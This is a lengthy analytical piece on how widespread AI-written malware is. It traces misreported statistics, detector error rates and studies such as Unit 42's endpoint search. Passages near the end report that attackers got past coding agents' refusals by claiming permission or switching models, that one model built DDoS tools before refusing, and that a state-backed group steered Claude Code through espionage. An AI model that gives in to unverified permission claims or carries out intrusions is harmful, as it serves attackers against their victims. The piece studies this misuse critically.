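Other outlets kept the two percentages apart. Security Today's *AI is Supercharging Old-School Cybercriminal Tactics* (2025) reprinted the release almost word for word on 13 October. Flying Solo's *Aussie businesses beware*, written for small firms, blurs the first figure by referring to generic threats "such as AI-generated malware", but still applies the second to the execution of malicious code. SecurityBrief Australia does the same, though it adds that ready-made malware is "often enhanced by AI-generated code", a claim that isn't in the release.

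### How two figures became one

The wording of the press release made the mistake easy. Elastic put both percentages in one sentence, with the AI-built loaders in the first half and Windows in the second, and began the next sentence with "AI-created malware". Elastic wrote that "malicious code execution on Windows nearly doubled to 32.5%". Without the word "execution", this would mean that malicious code on Windows nearly doubled, and a reader could easily assume that this meant the AI-built code mentioned just before.

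The word may have disappeared partly through translation. The English text on Brandsit looks like a translation from Polish. Its topic tag is still in Polish, and it recommends "human surveillance" of AI defences where Elastic recommends human oversight. The Polish word *nadzór* can mean either. If so, Elastic's English was translated into Polish and back.

Elastic's executive summary can cause the same confusion in another way. In it, Elastic says that its findings are closely connected and illustrates this with one imagined attack. The attacker uses AI-generated malware to steal passwords from a browser, gets into a cloud account with them, and then concentrates on execution. An attack might reasonably go this way, but each finding comes from a different count. Someone who remembers the example better than the counts may well think that the execution figure is about AI malware.

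Whoever wrote the Polish text probably had more than the press release. The 32.5% figure comes from the release, since Elastic's other texts give slightly different figures. But Brandsit also explains that stolen passwords supply a secondary market run by brokers and aren't used only for one-off thefts. That explanation closely follows Kerr's post and also appears in Elastic's executive summary. Brandsit leaves out the word "likely", which the writer probably saw, since both of those texts contain it.

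Brandsit presents the Windows situation as much more serious than the global one because 32.5% is bigger than 15.5%, but the first figure is a share and the second is a growth rate. A category can make up 32.5% of the total and still be shrinking. The article also opens by saying that the number of malware programs on Windows nearly doubled, then a paragraph later says that it was their share that nearly doubled.

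Elastic's earlier data reveal another problem with the merged claim. In the 2024 report, Windows accounted for about 66 of every 100 malware detections. If AI-made malware had risen from 16% to 32.5% of Windows detections, it would have gone from about 11 to about 21 of those 100. For AI-made malware to grow by only 15.5% across all systems, it would have had to fall sharply on Macs and Linux machines, for example from 10 detections to about 2. This assumes that the total number of detections and the mix of systems stayed the same, which they won't have done exactly. Still, a near doubling of AI-made malware's share on Windows fits badly with overall growth of 15.5%.

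### Did the January coverage come from Brandsit?

Brandsit gives no date for the article. It can't be older than Elastic's report of 8 October 2025, and a copy was online by April 2026, so it may have appeared before, during or after the January coverage.

The main evidence linking the January items to the Brandsit article is their shared mistake. Two writers who both report that "generic threats rose 15.5%" may simply have read the same release, but they are much less likely to have independently applied the 32.5% to AI-made malware and named the same three sectors, since the release does neither. The January items and the article therefore very probably have a common origin, which could be the article itself or, equally, a Polish press text that both drew on. A dated Polish original would settle the matter, but until one turns up, the direction of copying is open.

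### Where the three sectors came from

Brandsit attributes the remark about sectors to Przemysław Wójcik, president of AMP, Elastic's partner in Poland. The article paraphrases him as saying that these are no longer incidental attacks but mass campaigns against critical infrastructure, from energy through finance to healthcare. The remark comes directly after the two percentages, so it is easy to mistake for another of Elastic's findings.

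Wójcik may know of such attacks from AMP's own customers, but the article gives no cases, dates or numbers for them, so the remark counts only as an executive's opinion reported second-hand. AMP also has a commercial interest in the subject as Elastic's partner.

Elastic's public texts offer little support for the claim that hospitals, energy grids and banks were the targets. They break the data down by operating system, tactic, type of malware and cloud service, but not by the victims' industry. The full report may contain such a breakdown, but Elastic would probably have mentioned a wave of attacks on hospitals or power companies in its press release, which includes details as minor as the share of Azure signals from one kind of log. Even a breakdown by industry would partly reflect which industries buy Elastic's products.

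Kerr's description of the attackers also suggests that hospitals, energy grids and banks were not the targets. In the press release, Kerr speaks of "waves of opportunistic attacks with minimal effort". Targeting implies choosing a victim, but an opportunistic attacker takes whichever victims turn up. Someone who spreads a fake installer through search advertisements may infect a nurse's laptop at a hospital without having chosen the hospital. Mass campaigns reach hospitals, banks and power companies as they reach everyone else.

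The same process took place in the Australian coverage over a single day. The summary of the Australian release mentions breaches at Qantas, CommBank and Optus to illustrate how attackers test even secure organisations as they turn to AI, but it doesn't say that AI played a part in any of them. The best-known breach at Optus, a telecommunications company, became public in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. SecurityBrief Australia then wrote that the Elastic report had revealed "a marked impact observed across Australia", and its headline said that the attacks were targeting Australian organisations. In both countries, somebody seems to have added local or topical examples to a global report, and later readers mistook the examples for results.

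The last change, a small one, narrowed healthcare to "hospitals" and the energy sector to "energy grids". Healthcare also includes insurers, pharmacies and laboratories, and most of the energy sector is not the grid.

### Change Healthcare and MGM Resorts

Brandsit cites two attacks in the United States as proof of what the AI "revolution" costs. It says "automated ransomware" cost Change Healthcare $870 million and "AI-supported social engineering" (tricking people into giving access) cost MGM Resorts more than $100 million. Neither attack can be part of Elastic's data, which begin in June 2024, because MGM was attacked in September 2023 and Change Healthcare in February 2024.

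Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, processes medical claims and payments. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told the US Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a remote-access portal that had no second login check. They moved through the network, copied data, and released the ransomware nine days later. Bob does almost exactly this in the Australian case study, and none of the steps requires AI. The $870 million matches the cost UnitedHealth reported for the first quarter of 2024 alone. The cost for the full year was about $3 billion.

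MGM Resorts runs casinos and hotels, so it belongs to none of the three sectors. In an October 2023 filing with the US securities regulator, it estimated that the attack reduced its earnings by about $100 million, which matches Brandsit's figure. The company did not explain there how the attackers got in. According to press reports, they phoned the IT help desk and pretended to be an employee. This fits a November 2023 advisory from the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA about Scattered Spider, the group that Brandsit names. The advisory describes people who pose as help-desk staff by phone and text message and take over victims' phone numbers. An AI-generated voice could help with such calls, but the public record on MGM doesn't establish that the callers used one.

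The ransomware itself is also unlikely to have been written by AI. Both attacks involved ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, a ransomware family that criminals rented out to partners. It first appeared in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Its developers could have used an LLM for later versions, but neither company has reported any sign that they did.

### How often attackers hit these sectors

To show that attackers aim AI-written malware at banks, an analyst would have to collect attacks that used such malware and find that banks make up a larger share of the victims than they do for malware in general. The large yearly surveys count attacks by sector, whatever tools the attackers used, so they don't make this comparison.

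*Threat Landscape 2026*, from the European Union's cyber security agency (ENISA, 2026), covers 2025. Nearly a third of the incidents in the EU (31.8%) hit public administration. Finance and banking came fifth with 5.6%, behind manufacturing (6.9%), transport (8%) and business services (8.5%). Health and energy were not in the top five, so each had at most 5.6%.

The edition before that fits Elastic's data better because it covers nearly the same months. It analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. In that edition's sector chart (ENISA, 2025), energy and health each accounted for 2.3% of incidents or less, which is at most about 112 each in a year. Some of the incidents that ENISA could not assign to a sector may also have hit hospitals or energy companies. The two editions overlap by six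 months, so their counts can't be added.

Many of these incidents involved no malware on the victim's computers. In 2025, 51.3% of the activity that ENISA recorded consisted of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it. Ideology motivated 57.3% of all incidents. Shares of incidents are a poor measure of harm, because a bank whose website activists take down for an afternoon to protest its country's foreign policy counts the same as a hospital that loses its patient records.

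ENISA reports that financially motivated attacks were 29.3% of the total, and that the sectors they affected most included manufacturing, business services and public administration. It does not name energy, finance or healthcare among them. These attacks are the more relevant comparison for Elastic's report, which is mostly about criminals who steal and sell access.

Microsoft's figures give a similar ranking. The 2025 edition of its *Digital Defense Report*, which also covers July 2024 to June 2025, lists government, IT, and research and academia as the most affected sectors. In the edition for the following twelve months, Microsoft (2026) warns that states now enter critical infrastructure to steal data, prepare for later attacks, or destroy systems. It expects AI to strengthen a criminal economy that had already made it easier for newcomers to start.

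Brandsit's *Iran war hits financial sector* reports that in spring 2026 the internet company Akamai recorded a 245% rise in malicious traffic linked to the tensions over Iran, and that four in ten of the attacks were against banks. That share is about seven times what ENISA found for finance. The difference is at least partly due to method, because much of what Akamai saw was automated scanning for open services, which ENISA would rarely count as an "incident". Akamai's data, like Elastic's, also covers only its own customers.

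The three sectors are still not necessarily safe. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that criminals increasingly target hospitals, schools and local governments because they hold sensitive data and have little money for security. Ransomware groups also expect hospitals to pay quickly, since every day without working systems delays treatment. These reasons apply whether or not an LLM wrote the malware.

ENISA also publishes NIS360, a yearly assessment of how well prepared critical sectors are. According to it-daily's account of the 2026 edition, finance remains a preferred target, and the threats include DDoS attacks, ransomware, data theft and a growing number of frauds. These frauds increasingly use deepfakes, which are AI-generated fake voices or videos of real people. For example, an attacker could use a deepfake of a bank's director to order a transfer, which requires no malware. The assessment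 puts banking and electricity among the best-prepared sectors in the EU and health in the middle group.

### Cases in which AI may have played a part

Poland suffered serious attacks on both energy and healthcare around the time of the January coverage. In December 2025, attackers tried to destroy data at a Polish renewable energy operator with a wiper, a program that permanently erases files, but the grid kept working. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* says the attempt was attributed to Sandworm, a Russian group, and notes that such destructive attacks remain rare outside war zones. According to Brandsit, the Slovak security company ESET named the wiper DynoWiper and found that its code resembled earlier Sandworm tools. Many Poles would have remembered the attack in January, which may be why Wójcik listed energy first, if the remark dates from that month.

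CERT Polska, the national response team, investigated the December attacks and suspected that an LLM had produced the core of a second wiper, which it called LazyWiper. The attackers used LazyWiper against a manufacturing company, not the energy firms. Because the same campaign also hit the energy sector, this suspicion comes closer to the January story than anything in Elastic's public texts.

One Saturday night in early 2026, criminals encrypted important data at a regional hospital in Szczecin. All wards went back to paper records, and management asked other hospitals in the region for help. Brandsit's *Cyber attack on hospital in Szczecin, Poland* does not mention AI.

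Anthropic documented a clearer case in healthcare in August 2025, when it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare organisations, emergency services and government bodies. The agent searched for weak points, collected passwords, wrote or altered some of the tools and helped to decide how much money to demand. This is good evidence that AI, including some AI-written code, has helped to attack healthcare. But one criminal with at least 17 victims is not a mass campaign, and given the range of victims, the criminal seems to have been looking for anyone who might pay rather than for hospitals in particular.

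Financial institutions were among the targets in a second case from Anthropic, made public in November 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* recounts that a group Anthropic believes to be backed by the Chinese state manipulated Claude Code into spying on them, as well as on technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at the important decisions. Unlike opportunistic criminals, the attackers chose these targets. According to Anthropic, they relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools and used very little custom malware. So AI helped to attack financial institutions in this case, but AI-written malware played little part.

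Collections of AI-linked malware show no sign of mass campaigns against particular sectors either. The 12 samples that Unit 42 found on real endpoints came from organisations in three countries. The security company Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the malware it judged to be AI-assisted to known targeted attacks or known attackers. Analysts often can't tell whom a sample was meant for, so some of the other 98.6% may have gone to hospitals, utilities or banks.

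## How can analysts tell that malware was written with AI?

Analysts rarely see malware being written, so they have to infer how it was made from the finished file. Most of the evidence of AI authorship in the file is weak. The strongest evidence comes from AI companies' records and the attackers' own computers.

### The style of the code

Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, interviewed Lindsay Kaye, vice president of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security. As far as she knows, Kaye hasn't yet taken apart malware written entirely by AI in her current job, but she comes across malicious scripts that look AI-written. Their comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, stand out. Each function has one, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. Software companies consider this good practice, but Kaye says malware authors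 don't do it.

*AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports that two researchers at the security company Expel look for similar signs. Aaron Walton finds scripts whose comments are in Russian or full of emojis. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, says he could name the exact model behind a state-backed group's code, and that the emojis were one of the clearest signs. Scholes doesn't mention any independent confirmation.

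The language of the comments is a weaker sign of AI use than the emojis. The security company xorlab lists French comments among the signs that AI helped write a 2024 program for delivering AsyncRAT, a remote-control trojan, though it concedes that analysts can't always verify AI's involvement. French-speaking programmers also write French comments, but tidy comments in any language are unusual in such a file.

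Comments also disappear when a programmer compiles the code into instructions for the processor. A decompiler can partly reverse this, but it can't recover the comments. Kaye then looks at the log messages, the lines in which a program records its progress. In AI-written programs, they may all follow one pattern, with good spelling and, again, the occasional emoji. If the programmer has also scrambled the code to hinder analysis, even fewer clues remain.

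Kaye warns that not every file with these features comes from an LLM. She still finds placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass", which come from sample code on the web. Malware authors used to copy such samples by hand. Now an LLM may have passed them on, and analysts can't tell which happened from the name alone.

Analysts also can't tell from the quality of the code alone whether malware was written with AI. On The CyberWire's podcast *Only Malware in the Building* (2026), the threat researcher Selena Larson described some AI-written malware whose developer clearly didn't understand it, and some from good developers who simply work faster with AI.

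### Programs that detect AI-written code

Researchers can also make this judgement statistically, by training a detector on code of known origin and using it to label new code. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), earlier studies of code from Claude 3 found that the number of lines, blank lines, the share of comments and the complexity of the branching were especially informative. Detectors built for prose don't work well on code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them on code and found serious problems.

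Detectors of AI-written code can do very well on code that resembles their training data, but less well on other code. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector mainly on Python solutions to programming exercises. Its F1 score, which combines how much AI-written code a detector finds with how often its flags are right, was 0.993 out of 1 on similar code. The score fell to 0.845 on new languages and new kinds of software, where the detector caught 94% of the AI-written code but also flagged 24% of the human-written code as AI.

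The detector took one human solution for AI because it was short and had no comments, and it took a GPT-4 program full of explanatory comments for human work. Kaye and Walton would have judged both the other way round. The detector and Kaye and Walton may each be right about their own material, because people who write malware comment much less than people who write tutorials. Style can help identify AI-written code only when compared with what humans in the same field normally write, so a detector trained on exercises could easily misjudge malware.

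*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, supports this. It contains two million samples in nine programming languages, with AI-generated code from 77 models. Detectors trained on exercise-style code averaged an F1 score of 0.63 on similar code in the same languages, 0.42 when only the language was new, and 0.20 when only the kind of software was new. Over the whole test, every detector trained for the task scored below the 0.46 or so expected from random labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training but was asked to reason step by step, scored 0.62 on a small subset. Some human-written samples were wrongly flagged by every detector, but at least one detector caught each AI-written sample. Malware would be a new kind of software for most of these detectors, and it is often messier than the samples, because Orel and colleagues removed very short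 and badly structured code.

The results on edited code are better, but they show how well a classifier can tell which model wrote a program, not whether AI wrote it. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write 50,000 programs and trained a classifier to identify the model behind each one. It was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was 91% on versions without comments and spacing, 93% on versions with shortened names, and 85% on code that had been scrambled and then partly restored. Some edited versions scored higher than the originals, so these tests can't all have involved the same choice among 20 models. The classifier did worse on code that stayed scrambled. Tihanyi and colleagues think it relies on structure and on how data moves through a program, which don't change when comments are removed.

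But every one of those programs came from a known LLM, so the study didn't test whether the classifier could tell AI-written code from human-written code. The same limit applies to the best-known result for C, a language common in compiled malware, where *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95.4% accuracy in identifying the model. Both studies used source code. For compiled programs, Tihanyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which an author's style often survived compilation and could be identified with above-chance accuracy. This is encouraging, but it falls far short of a reliable test for AI-written malware in the form that reaches victims.

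The study closest to real malware is *MASCOT-Android* (2026), which applied two detectors, GPTZero and GPTSniffer, to the source code of Android malware. GPTSniffer found very strong signs of AI in few samples, but moderate signs in a substantial number. *MASCOT-Android* concludes that LLMs more often help to extend and refine malware than write all of it. However, the detectors also flagged some samples from before 2018, when no LLM could have helped. Those flags must be false positives, and some of the moderate signs in newer samples presumably are too.

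### What false alarms do to a count

Even a good detector can give a badly wrong estimate of how common AI-written malware is. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 malware samples, 3% are AI-written. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 285 AI-written samples and 485 others. Counting every flagged sample as AI-written would give an estimate of 7.7%, more than twice the true share.

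| Invented example | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Not AI-written | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 770 | 9,230 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 7.7% of the samples as AI-written, more than two and a half times the true share, and only 285 of those 770 flags (37%) are correct. It catches nearly all of the AI-written samples and wrongly flags only 5% of the human-written ones, but there are so many more human-written samples that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. If nobody had used AI, the detector would still flag 5% of the samples.

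At the error rates Chauhan and Nur measured on unfamiliar code, a detector would flag about 2,600 of the same 10,000 samples as AI-written, and only 11% of those flags would be correct.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total. The true share is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

(7.7% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 3%

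This gives the right answer only if the 5% false-alarm rate is accurate. If the analyst assumed 4% instead, the same 7.7% would give an estimate of 4.1%, and if the analyst assumed 7%, it would give 0.8%. When AI-written malware is rare, an error of a point or two in the false-alarm rate can affect the estimate more than everything else in the study.

A change in the false-alarm rate could also look like a rise in AI-written malware. If human malware authors changed their habits, perhaps by copying more code from well-documented projects, the false-alarm rate might rise from 5% to 7%. The detector would then flag 9.6% of samples, a quarter more than before, even though the amount of AI-written malware had not increased.

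A claim that some percentage of malware is AI-written is therefore hard to use without a false-alarm rate measured on malware rather than on students' exercises. Malware from before LLMs is an obvious test set, since any sample a detector flags as AI-written is a false alarm. The test is imperfect because today's human authors use newer languages and libraries, but it would reveal a detector that flags everything with neat comments.

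### Pasted replies and other leftovers

Malware authors can accidentally leave part of a chatbot's explanation in a script. This is much better evidence of AI use than a tidy comment, because a person is unlikely to write such a sentence themselves. The same mistake has occurred in published scientific papers. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that readers found the chatbot opening "As an AI language model" and the button label "Regenerate response" in them.

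Leftover text from a model's reply shows that somebody pasted the reply in, but not how much of the program the model wrote or whether the malware's author prompted it. Malware developers often reuse each other's code, as *MASCOT-Android* points out, so a single AI-written function can spread to programs whose authors never used a chatbot. When an agent writes directly to the project's files, nobody pastes in a reply, so these leftovers may become rarer even as AI use grows.

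Files outside the program can reveal more. Kaye's example of malware written fully by AI is VoidLink, a malware framework that the security company Check Point described in January 2026. IBM's *The newest AI malware vs. 40 years of hacker culture* calls it perhaps the first thoroughly documented case of a framework made with significant AI help. The developer had left planning documents and other working files exposed, which gave Check Point much more convincing evidence of AI use than the finished program alone would have. The host of a podcast from the website Tech Newsday took VoidLink as a sign of what capable developers can do with AI, not as a sign that AI-written malware was suddenly everywhere.

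### Prompts and service keys inside the file

Malware that calls an AI model while it runs needs instructions for the model and usually a service key, a code that identifies a customer's account to the AI company. Analysts can often find both in the file. LameHug, an infostealer that Ukraine's cyber response team linked to the Russian group APT28, came with 283 such keys, according to Wüest (2025). The keys are solid evidence that the developer meant the program to use an LLM.

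A person can write the prompts found in malware, so their presence isn't evidence that an LLM wrote the program. A prompt also doesn't prove that the model matters to the attack. daily.dev summarises a Unit 42 analysis of an infostealer that queries an OpenAI model for the names of evasion techniques, logs them and does nothing else with them. A count of files containing prompts would include it as AI-enabled malware, although removing the AI would change very little.

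Keys can at least give investigators a lead, because the AI company can see which account a key belongs to. But that account may belong to another victim. Cisco researchers told Axios that some attackers appear to use AI accounts and keys stolen from businesses (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

### Records held by AI companies

The company that runs a model can see its customers' prompts and the model's replies. If code in a reply matches malware from a real attack, there is little doubt that the model wrote it. Anthropic's reports on its own investigations draw on such records, and Google publishes similar reports on the misuse of its Gemini models.

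Outsiders mostly can't check AI companies' claims, because the companies publish summaries and selected cases rather than full records. Each company also sees only the activity on its own service. A criminal who runs a freely available model on a private computer leaves no record with any company, and one who splits the work between two services leaves only part of the record with each. The published cases are those that the companies' own monitoring caught, so they can't show how common it is to write malware with AI.

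AI companies also publish judgements that are less certain than evidence from a log. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, wrote that the company had found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw "that we believe was developed with the assistance of AI" (Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*). The word "believe" matters, but people tend to drop it when they repeat the claim, just as "likely" was dropped from Kerr's sentence about generic threats.

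### Prompt logs from attackers' own machines

Coding agents keep a history on the user's computer. The security company Red Canary shows that Claude Code's history file stores each prompt with the time and the project folder. A full log is the most direct evidence of how a program was written, because an analyst can see somebody ask for it, receive it, complain that it doesn't work and ask for changes.

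In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published a study of such files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

Talos writes of a "significant corpus" and gives no total, only numbers for some cases. One operation left 5 sessions, another left 64, and a third left two very long ones in which the AI carried out more than 4,200 actions, mostly typed commands.

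The requests fall into three groups:

- **Building malicious software.** Someone with little understanding of programming had a model write tools for DDoS attacks, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a serious flaw in web software, into a system for collecting passwords and keys. The target list held 9,180 hosts, and the results included data from 54.
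- **Scaling up crime.** One attacker had a chatbot built to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. Another set up an agent that searched small apps inside the messaging service Telegram for weaknesses, and in at least one case it copied an app's user database.
- **Finding vulnerabilities.** Some of these users were probably honest. One worked within the written limits of a real bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Others claimed permission that they probably didn't have.

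Talos gives no refusal rate, but it found that safeguards did little overall and that users could usually get past them by simply saying they were allowed to do the work. In the DDoS case, the model began refusing repeatedly, but only after it had delivered the basic tools. The attacker interested in Telegram also met refusals and switched to a model without safeguards. In the operation with 64 sessions, the model refused to attack a live website without written permission or to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, it took part in password attacks after the user claimed to own the site. Biasini acknowledged to Axios that the situation is difficult for the models because professional security testers make the same requests.

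Even a precise refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because users tend to ask again after a refusal. One task might produce ten refusals and still end in a working tool.

The study is strong evidence that attackers with very different levels of skill use AI to write malicious code. It can't show what share of attackers use AI this way, because Talos saw only those who carelessly left their files publicly accessible. More careful attackers may use AI more, less or differently. Talos also couldn't always tell criminals from security testers, and several of its main cases, including a bulk email operation, don't involve malware in the strict sense.

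Analysts still have to connect AI logs to malware found on the same server, as two of the cases show. One attacker installed cryptocurrency miners through poorly protected file-sharing programs, and 582 miners were connected at the peak. The attacker's server was full of AI conversations, but Talos reports that none of the recovered ones directly concerned the creation of the mining tools, so they don't establish that AI wrote the miner. In the React2Shell case, Talos recovered no conversations and relied instead on the standing instructions that the attacker had written for the AI, which were found alongside the resulting tools.

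Those tools also make it harder to identify a typical AI style. Their code contained duplicated passages, wrongly labelled vulnerabilities and features that didn't work as advertised. Kaye expects LLM code to look planned and well structured, and much of it may. But an analyst who had only this code and was looking for tidiness as a sign of AI could easily have concluded that a human wrote it in a hurry.

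### When ordinary programmers use AI too

Asking whether a program was written with AI made most sense when few programmers used AI. In 2023, more than 1.8 million developers were already using GitHub Copilot, one of the first popular coding assistants, according to figures that Chauhan and Nur cite. Malware authors use the same editors and free software libraries as other programmers. Some of those libraries now contain AI-written code, so malware may be partly written by an LLM even if its author wrote their own code by hand.

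Much malware will therefore mix human and AI-written code, which detectors often misclassify. Orel and colleagues tested detectors on human code that an LLM had rewritten or completed. Their best detector labelled 58% of it as fully AI-written and only 39% correctly. For the same set of files, a count of programs made with any AI help could be far higher than a count of programs written almost entirely by AI, and both could appear under the headline "AI-written malware".

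If 60% of all malware were AI-written, the invented detector, which catches 95% of AI-written malware and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, would be right in nearly 97% of its flags. Those flags would also be much less interesting, because they would mostly show that malware authors had adopted a common programming tool, as they once adopted code editors and search engines. It would be more useful to know whether the author could have made the program without AI, how much time AI saved, and whether the program does anything that older malware didn't. Analysts can't learn any of this by running a detector on the file, but they sometimes can from prompt logs, as with the DDoS operator whose questions showed little understanding of the code.

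## How much AI-written malware turns up in real attacks?

Analysts can rarely prove that AI wrote a given file, so nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the malware in real attacks is AI-written. The closest thing to a direct count is Unit 42's August 2026 study. McBroom searched the records of Palo Alto Networks' customers for 405 files that already had some link to AI and found that 12 had reached a customer's computer.

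### How Unit 42 counted

The 405 files came from WildFire, VirusTotal and published research. WildFire is a Palo Alto Networks service that runs suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated system where analysts can watch a program safely. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and have many security products check it. McBroom identified each file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents.

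The criteria were deliberately broad. A file qualified if AI was a working part of the malware, if AI played a part in its delivery, or if it just used an AI brand. The collection therefore ranges from ransomware that queries an LLM while it runs to cryptominers whose only link to AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename. Many of the 405 files were not AI-written malware in the strict sense.

McBroom then looked for the files in several sets of records. Endpoint records from December 2024 to June 2025 contained 12 of them, or 3%, and all 12 had set off alerts. About 15 to 20 were among the files that customers' firewalls and endpoint software had sent to WildFire between June 2024 and June 2025.

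McBroom sorts the other 97% into three kinds, without saying how many files belong to each:

- **Demonstrations** are the largest group. Researchers wrote them to show that a technique works. Many attack only the computer they run on or a private network, and some demand a ransom to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could ever collect the money.
- **Test files** come from organisations that upload known AI malware to check whether their defences catch it. The same file tends to arrive several times from one organisation within a short period, often during office hours.
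- **Imitations of AI products** are ordinary malware inside an installer that looks like a popular AI application.

McBroom calls the imitations "real threats to the people who download them", which seems to conflict with the statement that about 97% of the samples exist only in research repositories, sandboxes and testing platforms. Criminals make fake chatbot installers to infect people, but most home computers don't run Palo Alto Networks' software, so infections on them wouldn't appear in these records. McBroom also states the finding more cautiously, writing that Unit 42 found no evidence that the files had reached a customer, which is all the data can show.

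### The 12 files that reached customers

| Malware | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, a ransomware family | 8 | Several researchers judged that an LLM had written part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app that installs a backdoor | 1 | McBroom classes it as a "trojanized AI application" |
| Oyster, a backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | McBroom says attackers use AI to write delivery code of this kind |
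| Rhadamanthys, an infostealer | 1 | Earlier reporting tied it to an AI-assisted chain of infection |
| A file posing as part of the security product 360 Total Security | 1 | It came from campaigns that also used AI-branded lures |

(The text of the study mentions seven FunkSec files, but its list of hashes has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.)

Only FunkSec clearly counts as AI-written malware. The remark about Oyster concerns attackers in general, and McBroom offers no evidence that an LLM wrote this installer. With Rhadamanthys, AI was used somewhere in the delivery, but the infostealer itself may have been written without it. On a strict reading, the study found eight AI-written files on real endpoints, all versions of one program.

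McBroom also sees FunkSec's pace as a sign of AI, since its developer compiled all these versions between 1 and 6 January 2025. This is weak evidence, because a programmer who recompiles after every small fix can produce several versions in an afternoon, each with its own hash. The earlier assessments by other researchers are stronger evidence.

The number of files is also a poor indicator of the number of victims. Recipe Lister is a single file, but it appeared at more than 50 organisations and caused about 9,600 alerts, more activity than any other sample in the study. It is counted as "AI-enabled malware", but McBroom doesn't explain what AI contributed to it beyond the branding, so it may contain no AI-written code.

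### Why the 3% is hard to interpret

McBroom started with files already linked to AI and asked how many had reached customers, so the result doesn't mean that 3% of malware in real attacks is AI-written. Finding AI's share of all the malware on customers' machines would take far more work. Microsoft reports blocking about 4.7 million new malware files every day, or 405 files in less than eight seconds.

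The way files become known as AI malware probably explains much of the 97%. Researchers who build a demonstration announce that it uses AI, while a criminal who gets a loader from a chatbot has no reason to tell anyone. A list of files with a known AI link will therefore contain many demonstrations and very few of these loaders, whatever is happening in real attacks. In *The Agentic Era Arrives*, the security company Check Point wrote that analysts should now assume AI involvement in malware development "even when invisible". That is an assumption rather than a measurement, but if it's even partly right, most AI-written malware never had a chance of getting onto the list.

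Searching by hash narrows the result further, because a hash matches only identical files and changing a single byte changes the hash. If FunkSec's developer made a ninth version that nobody uploaded or reported, the search would have missed it. McBroom argues that AI makes new versions of malware quicker to produce. If so, a hash search will undercount AI-written malware more than other malware.

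The study came out in August 2026, but its endpoint records stop in June 2025. VoidLink, the framework that Check Point described in January 2026, is too recent to appear in them, and some of the 405 files may be too. The ransomware with the useless Bitcoin address fits the description of PromptLock, a New York University research project that the security company ESET found on VirusTotal in August 2025. Any file that first appeared after June 2025 could not be in the endpoint records but still counts towards the 97%.

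Unit 42's tone has changed since the period its data cover. Two days after the study appeared, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported the team's view that AI had given attackers the advantage over defenders. In October, *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) described an operation that used custom malware. A month later, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described intrusions that AI agents had carried out with standard tools. Such intrusions could become common without raising the count of AI-written files.

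The old data are still useful for assessing Elastic's figures, because they fall entirely within the period of Elastic's report. McBroom found one clearly AI-written malware family on the computers of another large vendor's customers. This doesn't support Elastic's inference about AI, but it doesn't refute it either, because McBroom didn't examine the kind of files that Elastic calls generic.

Most of all, the study lacks a comparison group. Suppose McBroom had also picked 405 ordinary malware files from VirusTotal and run the same search. Many of those would also have been test uploads or have hit only other vendors' customers. If 12 had turned up, AI-linked malware would have done just as well as ordinary malware, but if 100 had, it would have done much worse. Kovacs's headline says that AI speeds up malware development but not "its success rate", and McBroom concludes that malware authors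 haven't yet managed to use AI to get past a defended environment. Both claims may be true, but supporting them would take a success rate for ordinary malware, which the study doesn't have.

Palo Alto Networks' claim that its products "detected and blocked every sample" that tried to reach a customer covers only files among the 405, all of which somebody had recognised as malware and linked to AI. A program that the products missed and nobody else reported couldn't be on that list. The result shows that the products caught the known files, but it can't show how many unknown ones got through.

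### Attacks by groups that use AI

The highest growth figure comes from the US security company CrowdStrike, which reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) gives no number of attacks for either year, so a reader can't tell whether they rose from 100 to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

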